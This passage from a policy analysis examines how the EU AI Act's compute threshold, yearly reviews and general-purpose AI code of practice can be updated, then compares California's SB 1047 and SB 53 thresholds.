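A developer can also train a small model on answers or worked solutions written by a large one, which passes on much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the computation. The Act's drafters anticipated this. Recital 111, part of the explanatory preamble, includes the generation of synthetic data in the total computation. Under the Commission's guidelines, the total for a distilled or compressed model also includes the computation behind the original, as Technology's Legal Edge explains.

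The compute used to generate synthetic data is hard to measure. If a competitor owns the large model and the developer only buys access to it, the developer cannot know how much compute went into the model's answers. Erben and colleagues add that an auditor would struggle to tell whether a dataset contains machine-written text, let alone which model wrote it. They would leave synthetic data out of the count, which is easier to administer but hard to reconcile with the recital.

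Read literally, Article 52 also requires a notification when a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models. But the presumption does not apply below that threshold, so the provider decides for itself whether its model does, and the Commission learns of the model only if the provider reports it or someone else alerts the Commission.

How much this weakens the threshold depends on how closely capability still tracks training compute. Erben and colleagues wrote that refining existing models with little compute could make compute thresholds useless, but they saw no sign of this in 2025. That assessment is less reliable now, because the *International AI Safety Report* found that refinement accounts for a growing share of capability gains. Low training compute has therefore become weaker evidence that a model is harmless. High training compute is still good evidence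 that a model is near the frontier, because leading developers continue to increase the compute they use for training.

Heim and Koessler defend the threshold more narrowly, as an initial filter. Training compute is a measure available early, and it is hard to game because cutting it generally makes a model worse. They argue that other evidence, such as capability tests, should then determine which safeguards a model needs. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, takes the same view and adds that any such filter needs a mechanism for updating it. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE, 2025) objects that relying on a single number abandons the Act's original technology-neutral approach. That description is fair, but the alternatives Heim and Koessler consider, such as capability tests and user numbers, become available only once a model exists.

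### The steps of a delegated act

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, in light of developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The same provision lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators. It sets no deadline, and the Commission decides when a change is necessary. The yearly review required elsewhere in the Act does not cover the threshold.

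The procedure is in the EU AI Act's *Article 97*.

| Step | Length |
|---|---|
| The Commission gathers evidence and drafts the act | No limit |
| It consults experts from every member state | No limit |
| It adopts the act and notifies Parliament and Council | Notification follows as soon as it adopts the act |
| Parliament or Council may object | Three months, or six if either asks for an extension |
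| The act enters into force | Only if neither has objected |

The objection period can also end early if Parliament and Council both tell the Commission that they will not object. A new threshold adopted in early December 2026 would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest, or in June if the period were extended. If Epoch AI's trend continued, frontier training compute would grow by about half in three months and more than double in six.

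The power lasts five years, until the end of July 2029, and then renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before it expires.

The Commission has more freedom to change the compute threshold at which a model counts as "general-purpose". The Act does not set this threshold, so the European Commission (2025) set one in guidelines published in July 2025. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission consulted the public on the guidelines from 22 April to 22 May and published them about two months later. It could change the figure in the same way, without asking Parliament or the Council. However, a figure in the guidelines has less authority than one in the Act, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the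 Act.

### The attempt to revise the number

Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Joint Research Centre (2025) worked closely with the AI Office to run a pool of outside experts studying how to identify models with systemic risk. In a study for this project, Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, with reviews twice a year. The opinions in the study are theirs, not the Commission's.

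In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, a report for the regulatory news service MLex, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote that as of late July 2025 France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, supported a revision and a mechanism for rebuttal. The Commission planned to brief member states at an AI Board meeting on 18 September. It preferred to keep the threshold separate from the wider simplification of EU digital rules, and the Omnibus did not change it.

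In February 2026 an internal Commission note set out which of the Act's secondary rules would come first that year. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the priorities included procedural rules for general-purpose models, and that the Commission had lowered the priority of the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. Two days later, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) summarised the note, relying on MLex's reading. Its headline listed a "compute-threshold review" among the priorities and "systemic-risk criteria" among the items set aside.

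The two accounts are probably compatible. The threshold is in Article 51 and the designation criteria are in Annex XIII, and the Commission needs separate acts to change them, so it could have planned to review the threshold and leave the criteria for later. LexisNexis adds that it was unclear whether the lower priority ruled out adoption in 2026. The Commission could also review the threshold without revising it, and in April Bertuzzi reported that it had still not committed to an update.

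When the Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026, the threshold was still at its 2023 level. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that on 16 November the AI Office presented the Act's Advisory Forum with a survey of recent technical developments, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Revising the threshold would need evidence of this kind, but Uuk does not report that the AI Office proposed a revision.

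The route that legislators designed for quick changes has produced none in 28 months, while the full legislative procedure produced the Omnibus in eight. This is probably because only the Omnibus had a deadline. Leaving the threshold unchanged also doesn't commit the Commission to anything, since it can handle difficult cases individually through rebuttals.

### Raising the threshold or keeping it

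The practical argument for a higher threshold is that the Commission cannot study dozens of models properly. Erben and colleagues would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced, and think the current figure catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the pace and resourcing of enforcement already drew criticism in October. The Commission's workload will grow in August 2027, when providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 must comply. Most of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list date from before August 2025, although providers will have withdrawn some of them by the 2027 deadline.

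National interest also helps explain France's position. The list includes two models from the French company Mistral, at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and both would fall below a threshold of 10^26. That doesn't make the argument for a higher threshold wrong, because neither model is anywhere near the 2026 frontier.

The argument for keeping the threshold at 10^25 FLOP is that a given amount of training compute now produces a more capable model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research which found that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. Over the three years since the political agreement, that is four doublings, or a factor of 16. A developer who uses 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 gets roughly the capability that 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP would have produced in December 2023. If legislators were right to worry about a model at the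 threshold then, they should worry more about one today, and far more companies can afford to build one. This reasoning arguably supports lowering the threshold.

Heim and Koessler accept the point about algorithms but also see reasons to raise the threshold. Experience may show that models of a given size are less dangerous than people feared. Society also adapts, for instance when defenders use AI to find and fix the weaknesses that attackers would exploit.

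Much of the disagreement is about whether the category is meant for models that are dangerous in themselves or for those that lead the field. Legislators chose the second when they defined high-impact capabilities in the Act by comparison with the most advanced models. By that definition, 10^25 FLOP is too low. People who care mainly about absolute danger have good reason to dislike the definition, but the Commission cannot change it by moving the threshold.

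A single increase in the threshold would soon be outdated. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold of 10^26 would therefore soon cover about as many models as 10^25 did in mid-2025. Erben and colleagues' recommendation has become outdated in the same way. At the trend rate, frontier training compute grew about tenfold in the 17 months after the expert project ended in June 2025, so 10^26 was about as far behind the frontier in November 2026 as 10^25 had been when the project ended. The Commission would have to revise the threshold regularly unless it tied it to the size of the largest training runs.

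Frequent changes to the threshold make it harder for companies to know which duties will apply to them. Erben and colleagues estimate that a training run lasts two to six months. If the Commission lowered the threshold during a run, a company could start outside the category and finish inside it. Raising the threshold avoids this problem because it only removes duties, though companies that have already paid for compliance may feel cheated. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish non-binding forecasts of the threshold. Even these would help, because a company planning a model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP currently cannot tell whether the extra duties will still apply when the model is ready.

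The case for raising the threshold to at least 10^26 FLOP is therefore strong, provided that designation works. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, partly on a stronger model's outputs, would fall outside the presumption under the higher threshold, and the Commission would need usable criteria to designate it. According to both accounts of the February note, those criteria were among the work the Commission had set aside.

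## The EU's first yearly review of banned and high-risk uses

The AI Act sets no date for reviewing the compute threshold, but it requires the Commission to check the lists of banned and high-risk uses once a year. The Commission published its first check on 20 May 2026, more than nine months late. It left the high-risk list unchanged and found one gap in the bans, concerning AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. Thirteen days earlier, negotiators for Parliament and the Council had agreed to ban such systems.

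### The review calendar

The dates come from *Article 112* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. The last column shows who can act on the result.

| What the Commission reviews | Deadline | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | Every year | Parliament and Council, by new legislation |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | Every year | The Commission, by delegated act |
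| The eight areas that group the high-risk uses | 2 August 2028, then every four years | Parliament and Council, by new legislation |
| The whole Act | 2 August 2029, then every four years | Parliament and Council, by new legislation |

The Commission can add a use to Annex III only if it belongs to one of the eight existing areas, such as employment, education or law enforcement, and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. To cover a harmful product that fits none of these areas, lawmakers would have to pass a statute. To remove a use, the Commission must show that it no longer poses a high risk and that overall protection would not fall. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, as they do for the compute threshold.

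The Commission must report its findings on the bans to Parliament and the Council and propose amendments "if necessary", but it cannot change the bans itself. Leaving that decision to legislators makes sense because a ban takes a product off the market in 27 countries. But Article 112 sets no consequence for a late report, so the yearly check depends on the Commission reporting on time.

### Evidence from the previous year

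The Act requires this review every year from its entry into force on 1 August 2024, so the first report was due in August 2025. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), COM(2026) 234, came out almost 22 months after the Act entered into force.

The Commission first consulted the member states at meetings between 13 May and 5 June 2025. Most of those at the meeting on bans saw no need to change the list, and nine confirmed this in writing. Many saw no need to change Annex III either, and seven of them said so in writing.

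A public consultation followed from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society organisations. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new bans, and about 20% proposed changes to the high-risk list. The consultation was mainly about how to apply the high-risk rules, and the Commission counted everyone who skipped the questions about the lists as satisfied with them. The responses are therefore useful for identifying specific concerns, but they do not show how many people thought the lists were adequate.

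The Commission looked for evidence of actual harm in an OECD database that automatically collects reports of AI incidents, mostly from the media. The database contained 3,791 incidents dated between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws, such as those on copyright and data protection. About 10% involved regulated products, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles. The Commission also set aside deepfakes that merely lacked a label and risks that were still hypothetical.

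The Commission analysed about 30% of the incidents, or roughly 1,140, more closely. It compared two thirds of these with the bans and one third with Annex III. It gave only approximate shares because the database's short summaries often left out details needed to classify an incident.

This method can find harms that journalists have already noticed. It is poorly suited to detecting a capability jump, because a new ability would appear in the sample only after it had hurt someone or nearly done so.

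When the Commission published its findings, the newest incident was almost twelve months old and the oldest more than 28. The member states' views were about a year old, and the consultation had closed ten months earlier. By METR's January 2026 trend estimate, the length of task that leading models could complete grew more than sixfold between the newest incident and publication. The Commission had all the evidence from these three exercises before the August 2025 deadline, so most of the evidence's age came from the time it took to analyse it and finish the report.

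### What the Commission decided to watch

One member state asked whether therapy chatbots should count as high-risk, and many respondents to the consultation raised the same concern about both therapy chatbots and AI companions. A chatbot sold as treatment for a mental health condition is likely to count as a medical device and have to meet medical device rules. The European Commission thought the Act's bans on manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities might cover the most harmful of the other chatbots. It accepted that most of the rest don't match any high-risk use listed in Annex III, but chose to collect more evidence before proposing anything.

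None of the eight areas obviously covers a therapy chatbot either. If covering one requires a new area, the Commission does not have to consider adding it until August 2028, and legislators would then have to pass a statute.

The Commission also kept scams under review. The existing bans may apply to AI intended for fraud, but only if it causes significant financial harm, and the Commission wanted to see how national authorities interpret "significant".

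Many incidents involved political disinformation. This falls within the area of justice and democratic processes, but does not clearly match any of the uses listed there. The Commission planned to address part of the problem with guidelines clarifying when a deepfake campaign counts as AI intended to influence how people vote. Issuing guidelines would be faster than amending the list, but they can only interpret the uses already on it.

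Another member state suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could damage critical infrastructure or compromise databases. The Commission replied that various EU laws seemed to cover the risk sufficiently, citing the Cyber Solidarity Act and a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, and marked the issue for monitoring. Because the ban would apply only to systems intended for malware, it would probably not cover a general-purpose model that can write malware but was built for ordinary programming.

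The Commission identified one "potential regulatory gap", which concerns AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It concluded that the bans on manipulation and exploitation do not apply to these systems, because they do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. The report proposed no legislation. A footnote still described the flexible start date for the high-risk rules as under negotiation, although the deal of 7 May had replaced it with fixed dates.

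### How the ban came about

Political pressure for a ban came from a scandal in January 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of women and minors. European Newsroom, a joint service of European news agencies, cites a CNN count of at least 6,700 such images on 5 and 6 January. On 15 January, 57 members of the European Parliament called for a ban under the AI Act. MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) noted that the Commission had missed its August deadline for reviewing the banned uses.

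Spain proposed an amendment to ban sexual deepfakes that month, according to the Government of Spain's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026). By 11 February, a Council working paper contained similar texts from Spain and France, as Agence Europe's *France and Spain want to amend AI Act* reported. The Omnibus was already before the Council, so they could attach the ban to it. In the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported the aim, though Slovenia warned against duplicating other EU laws. Finland objected that new bans would delay the Omnibus and give companies too little notice before August.

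*AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries' position* (Bertuzzi, 10 March 2026) reports that the Council added the ban to its draft position at the last minute, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the whole package. Less than a year earlier, most of the member states at the Commission's meeting had seen no need for new bans.

The Commission was less certain. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, told Parliament in January that it was considering a ban. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes* reported that in a later written answer she pointed to existing laws, starting with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. AlgorithmWatch (2026), which campaigned for the ban, replied that the Digital Services Act mainly addresses how such images spread on platforms and that national laws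 vary widely. A ban in the AI Act would also apply to the companies that supply the tools.

The review ran alongside this process and did not cause the ban, though at most it may have removed a legal doubt. On 11 March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the Commission had told the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky by letter that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. At least one legislator therefore had this conclusion before the final negotiations, but the Council's draft already contained the ban. In the final law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU mention the duty to keep the bans under review, but they justify the change by pointing to the spread of these systems and do not cite the Commission's findings.

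The Commission already knew of the relevant incidents and had the consultation responses in July 2025, four months before it proposed the Omnibus without a ban on sexual images. If it had finished the review on time, it could have included the ban in its original proposal, before the Grok scandal and without the late dispute among member states.

The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The revision lag was 11 months counted from the Grok scandal, or 18 months counted from the end of the Commission's incident sample.

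The new rule covers general image generators as well as apps built to undress people in photographs. A company may not put one on the market if the generator can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the banned material without significant technical changes, unless the company has built in adequate safeguards. Using any AI system to make such material is also illegal. According to the European Parliament and Council of the EU, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the production of such material. Companies will therefore have to improve their safeguards as better methods appear, even if the law is not amended again.

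Verfassungsblog (2026), otherwise critical of the Omnibus, called the ban a good rule that closes a real gap. National authorities still have to enforce it, and in late November 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for doing so (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026).

### Whether revision has to wait for experience

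The Commission's main reason for changing so little was that nobody had enough experience with the rules. National authorities could not enforce the bans until August 2026, the high-risk duties had not started, and the Commission had not finished its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Most member states had made the same argument in 2025.

Part of the review was out of date when it was published in May 2026. The European Commission wrote that a more substantive evaluation of the bans would become possible after they had applied for at least a year. They had already applied for more than 15 months, though without enforcement. The Commission's statement fits mid-2025, when it was collecting its evidence, much better than the publication date.

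The argument is sound for judging the effects of a rule. Nobody can tell whether a ban deters companies, or whether the high-risk duties make recruitment software fairer, until companies have to comply. Unfinished guidelines also make it harder to revise the list, because legislators or the Commission might add a use that an existing entry already covers. However, the Commission is responsible for writing those guidelines.

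Deciding whether a harmful use is missing from a list requires only a careful reading of the law and evidence that the use does serious harm. The Commission found the gap on sexual images by comparing reported incidents with the wording of the bans, and legislators agreed to close it before any authority could enforce the original bans.

If the argument held in general, rules could not be revised before they apply. But in the same document, the Commission says the Act's system of monitoring and revision works "even before specific provisions enter into application", and gives the high-risk rules as its example. The duties for Annex III uses now start in December 2027, so a year of experience would take the Commission to December 2028. If it then took as long to publish its findings as it did the first time, the report would appear in late 2029, and a delegated act would normally take at least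 three more months.

A more workable approach would be for the Commission to wait for enforcement experience before removing a use or rewriting a duty, but to add a use once there is good evidence of harm that the law does not cover. Article 7 of the Act already comes close to this for additions to Annex III, which require a risk comparable to those on the list but no enforcement experience.

If counted from the Act's entry into force, the second yearly check would be due in August 2026, only ten weeks after the first report came out. The Commission says only that its next assessment is due in 2026 and that it will publish the findings once they are final. There was no sign of a second report by early December. A report published before the end of the year could draw on at most five months of enforcing the original bans and none of applying the high-risk duties.

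## The EU code of practice: general duties with changeable detail

The AI Act's compute threshold and its lists of uses go out of date because they are so specific. Article 55 sets out, in general terms, the duties of providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, so very little in it can go out of date. A code of practice published in July 2025 supplies the detail, and the EU can revise the code without new legislation or a delegated act.

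### From the statute to the individual model

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate a model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but gives little detail. Evaluations must reflect the state of the art and include deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, and providers must report incidents without undue delay. It does not state which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The Act also defines systemic risk broadly. The definition covers risks that are specific to high-impact capabilities, could spread at scale and would significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole (Future of Life Institute, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*).

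The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third, whose text is in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains ten commitments that a provider can follow to comply with Article 55. The provider first writes a safety framework for assessing and limiting the systemic risks of its models. It then assesses each model under that framework and explains the results in a Model Report, which it must normally give to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market.

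| Layer | Who writes it | When a review is due |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | Parliament and Council | By August 2029, then every four years, with the rest of the Act |
| Code of practice | Independent experts appointed by the Commission | At least every two years |
| Safety framework | The company | Every 12 months once a model is on the market, or sooner if the company has reason to doubt the framework or its own compliance with it |
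| Model Report | The company | When something materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable, and at least every six months for the company's most capable models |

The code sets review dates only for the two layers that companies write. The two-year review interval for the code itself comes from the European Commission's FAQ. The experts who led the drafting had suggested that interval and also wanted emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases. The FAQ provides for regular reviews and extra guidance but not emergency updates. If METR's 3.6-month doubling time held for two years, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about a hundredfold between reviews.

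The six-month rule for Model Reports will probably matter less than the full assessment that the code requires before each release. The rule applies only to a company's most capable models, and it lapses if the company is about to release a better one within a month. Anthropic released a new Opus model about every two months in 2026, so its models rarely remain its most capable for long.

Parts of the code adjust without review. Companies must use evaluation methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", so they have to adopt better ones as researchers develop them. The security rules exempt any model that is less capable than one the public can already download, and the exemption widens as downloadable models improve. Other details can become outdated. The attackers a company must plan for include outsiders with up to €1 million and roughly the skills of ten experienced professionals. The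 same money will buy a stronger attack as AI makes hacking cheaper.

### A danger that is not on the lists

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code also lists fourteen capabilities that could be sources of risk. If a model became able to design trading schemes that could crash a financial market, that ability would be on neither list.

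The company has a fair chance of noticing. It must run quick tests throughout the model's life, monitor the model after release and take account of incidents and near misses. Its more thorough evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. But the company decides when to run the quick tests, and the code ties the thorough evaluations to risks the company has already identified. A company could test carefully for cyber and biological dangers, miss the model's ability to crash markets, and still not clearly breach any clause.

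Once the company knows about the ability, it must consider whether the risk is systemic. Measure 2.1 requires it to list possible risks under five broad headings, including public security and society as a whole, and the code gives economic security as an example. The code's list of capabilities is expressly non-exhaustive. Under Recital 9, signatories should also interpret the code in light of its purpose, because AI develops so fast. The company therefore cannot ignore the ability just because it is not listed. It can still conclude that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models, or could not spread at scale, in which case most of the remaining duties no longer apply.

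The AI Office has a quick way to influence that judgement. Under Measure 2.1, signatories must take account of relevant information that the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel sends them or publishes. If the AI Office issued a warning about models that could crash markets, every signatory would have to consider it when next identifying risks, and nobody would need to amend the code.

If the company accepts that the risk is systemic, it must test the ability, work out how harm could occur and estimate its probability and severity. It must normally also bring in independent evaluators. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the four named risks, it must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For an unnamed risk, it may use other criteria if such levels are unsuitable. In both cases the company sets its own limit, but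 it must justify that limit and leave a safety margin. If the model fails the company's criteria, the company must restrict it, withdraw it or add safeguards, and then reassess it.

The timing of the company's report to the AI Office depends on how the ability arose. If it came from further training, the company must finish a new assessment and update the Model Report before releasing the changed version. If users discover it in a model already on the market, the company has "a reasonable amount of time" to update the report and then five business days to share it. Fixed deadlines for a first report apply only once the model has contributed to a serious incident. They range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to property, counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement.

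### Eleven months of drafting

Article 56 of the Act, reproduced online as *Codes of practice*, required a code by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force. The AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They published drafts in November, December and March and the final version on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, declared it adequate on 1 August, the day before the duties began.

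By then 26 companies had signed, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Euronews (2025). Meta refused, arguing that the code restricts innovation. xAI signed only the safety chapter and, as TechInformed reported, criticized the rest of the code as "overreach". No Chinese company was on the first list. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, plus xAI for the safety chapter. It does not explain the lower number, but signatories may withdraw at any time. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are still absent.

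Companies that do not sign the code must still comply with Article 55. The European Commission expects them to explain how their own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. The code therefore serves as a benchmark even for Meta. For companies that do sign, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

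The text of the code has not changed since July 2025, but signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply it consistently. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that in July 2026, days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI set out how its safety work matches the code.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) came out in October, when companies had been working with the code for more than 15 months. It examines Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company answers for systemic risk. The code divides this responsibility into four roles: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board that it is adequate. The study concentrates on how companies assign these roles because it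 finds the greatest need for clarification there. It interprets the commitment from its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives companies a checklist for assigning the roles.

### The case for general duties

One advantage of the code is speed. The drafters needed about eleven months from the first invitation to the final text, while the first technical standard for high-risk systems took 41 months from the Commission's request. They also thought later reviews could be less thorough than the original drafting. A company can revise its own framework even faster.

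The other advantage of a duty to assess systemic risks is that, at least on paper, it isn't limited to what its wording describes, as a ban or a list is. In July 2025 the code mentioned non-consensual intimate images among the risks that signatories should draw on, ten months before the Commission reported the gap in the bans. It also listed the ability to automate AI research, which METR was measuring at Anthropic by late 2026.

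General duties still need a fixed rule about who owes them. The leading drafters wrote the safety chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the code, they urged the Commission to raise the compute threshold or find another way to limit the duties to the frontier.

### Who decides what the duties mean

The main objection is that companies write much of their own standard. They choose the level of risk they will accept, and the code defines "best practice" as whatever providers of the most capable models accept as best. The drafters partly guarded against this by defining the state of the art as going beyond best practice. Companies must also defend their choices to the AI Office in reports they may redact only where national security laws require it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter a minimum standard of practice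 and the clearest account so far of what the EU expects.

These safeguards work only if officials can tell a good justification from a poor one. The leading drafters called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and complained that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier AI development. The survey of technical developments that the AI Office presented in November 2026 suggests that someone now has that job, though critics were still complaining about resources that autumn. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, concluded that the code's success would depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it.

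Vague duties are also harder to enforce. *EU Commission Publishes its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a guide by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the final version gives less detail on what a safety framework should contain and relies more on general principles. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the code also has no formal performance indicators, although the Commission considered its reporting commitments adequate for now. Vagueness is a problem for companies too. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, an analysis of the December 2024 draft, argued that ambiguous wording would give the AI Office wide discretion over what they must do.

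The chain of documents partly answers this objection, because a company's framework is more specific than the code. At least once a year, the company must record where and why it departed from its framework, which gives the AI Office something definite to check. This doesn't help when a company never treats a risk as systemic. xAI had signed the safety chapter months before the Grok scandal of January 2026. That does not prove a breach, since xAI could argue that the risk was not systemic. The AI Office also had no enforcement powers until August, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Still, the general duty did not prevent the harm, and legislators then passed a specific ban.

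Because the code's detail can be changed without legislation, it can also be changed without involving legislators. Verfassungsblog (2025) argued that the third draft went beyond the obligations in the Act, and that the Commission would exceed its powers by approving it unchanged. That objection is now somewhat weaker, because signing is voluntary and the Omnibus has since removed the Commission's power to approve such a code by a formal legal act. Some members of the European Parliament had the opposite worry, alleging that last-minute changes had removed or weakened provisions on risk, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

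A company can loosen its own framework in the same way. It must log the change with reasons and show the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it, but it does not need approval beforehand. It has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The code itself is probably easier to loosen than to tighten. When the text changes, the European Commission will invite signatories to sign the new version. Companies have good reason to sign a weaker version, but they can decline a stricter one. If they decline, the Commission's best response would be to find the old version no longer adequate, which would make following it much weaker evidence of compliance. CADE notes that the Commission's 2025 opinion allows such a reassessment. The first two-year review is due by the summer of 2027.

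## California's fixed definition and yearly recommendations, and the New York and Illinois laws

The EU lets the Commission change its compute threshold by delegated act. California considered giving a state office a similar power in two bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024, and legislators removed the power from the second, SB 53, shortly before passing it a year later. SB 53 therefore fixes a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in statute, and a state department can recommend changes once a year but cannot make them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

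### A threshold set by regulation

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both chambers had passed it by the end of August. The bill's final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down completely before they began training it. It would also have required them to hire an outside auditor every year.

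These duties applied to a "covered model", meaning one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and used computing that cost more than $100 million at market prices. The operations threshold came from a 2023 federal order. A separate rule covered companies that refined an existing covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million.

The state's Government Operations Agency had to issue regulations updating both compute figures by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. If it missed the first deadline, the original figures would stay in force until it acted. The agency had to aim for thresholds that would cover models posing a significant risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It had to consider how much computation had gone into models already identified as likely to cause such harm, along with federal thresholds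 and the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies.

A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each regulation. The governor would have appointed five of its nine members, subject to Senate confirmation, and legislative leaders the other four. Members could not have a financial interest in any company the board regulated.

The agency could not change the dollar amounts, which the bill adjusted only for inflation, so lowering the compute threshold could not have extended the law to a model that cost less than $100 million to train. The cost test would also have narrowed the definition as computing got cheaper. If cloud prices had fallen in line with Epoch AI's trend for chips, a training run that cost exactly $100 million in 2024 would have cost about $45 million two years later, and the law would no longer have covered it, whatever threshold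 the agency had chosen. That would have protected small companies, but also anyone who found a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

In his message vetoing SB 1047, quoted in a 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Newsom objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He added that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". SB 1047 had a mechanism for updating at least its compute thresholds, while the law he signed a year later has only a procedure for giving advice.

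### How SB 53 lost the same power

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report advised policymakers to make thresholds easy to update and to be ready to switch to a different measure if training compute stopped being a good guide.

According to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he broadened SB 53 on 9 July into a transparency bill for the largest AI companies, drawing on the working group's recommendations. One version of the bill let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered.

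Legislators later replaced the Attorney General's power with a yearly report from the Department of Technology. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September, lists this among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, likewise reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill.

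Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, less than six months after Wiener's July announcement. California moved faster than the EU did with its Omnibus, but the comparison somewhat overstates California's speed because the state's legislators had already spent most of 2024 debating the same subject.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the California Department of Technology, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. As in the EU, the computation a model uses to answer questions does not count.

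The Act divides developers into two tiers.

| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to | A frontier developer whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| Report published with each new or substantially modified model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and languages | The same, plus summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments |
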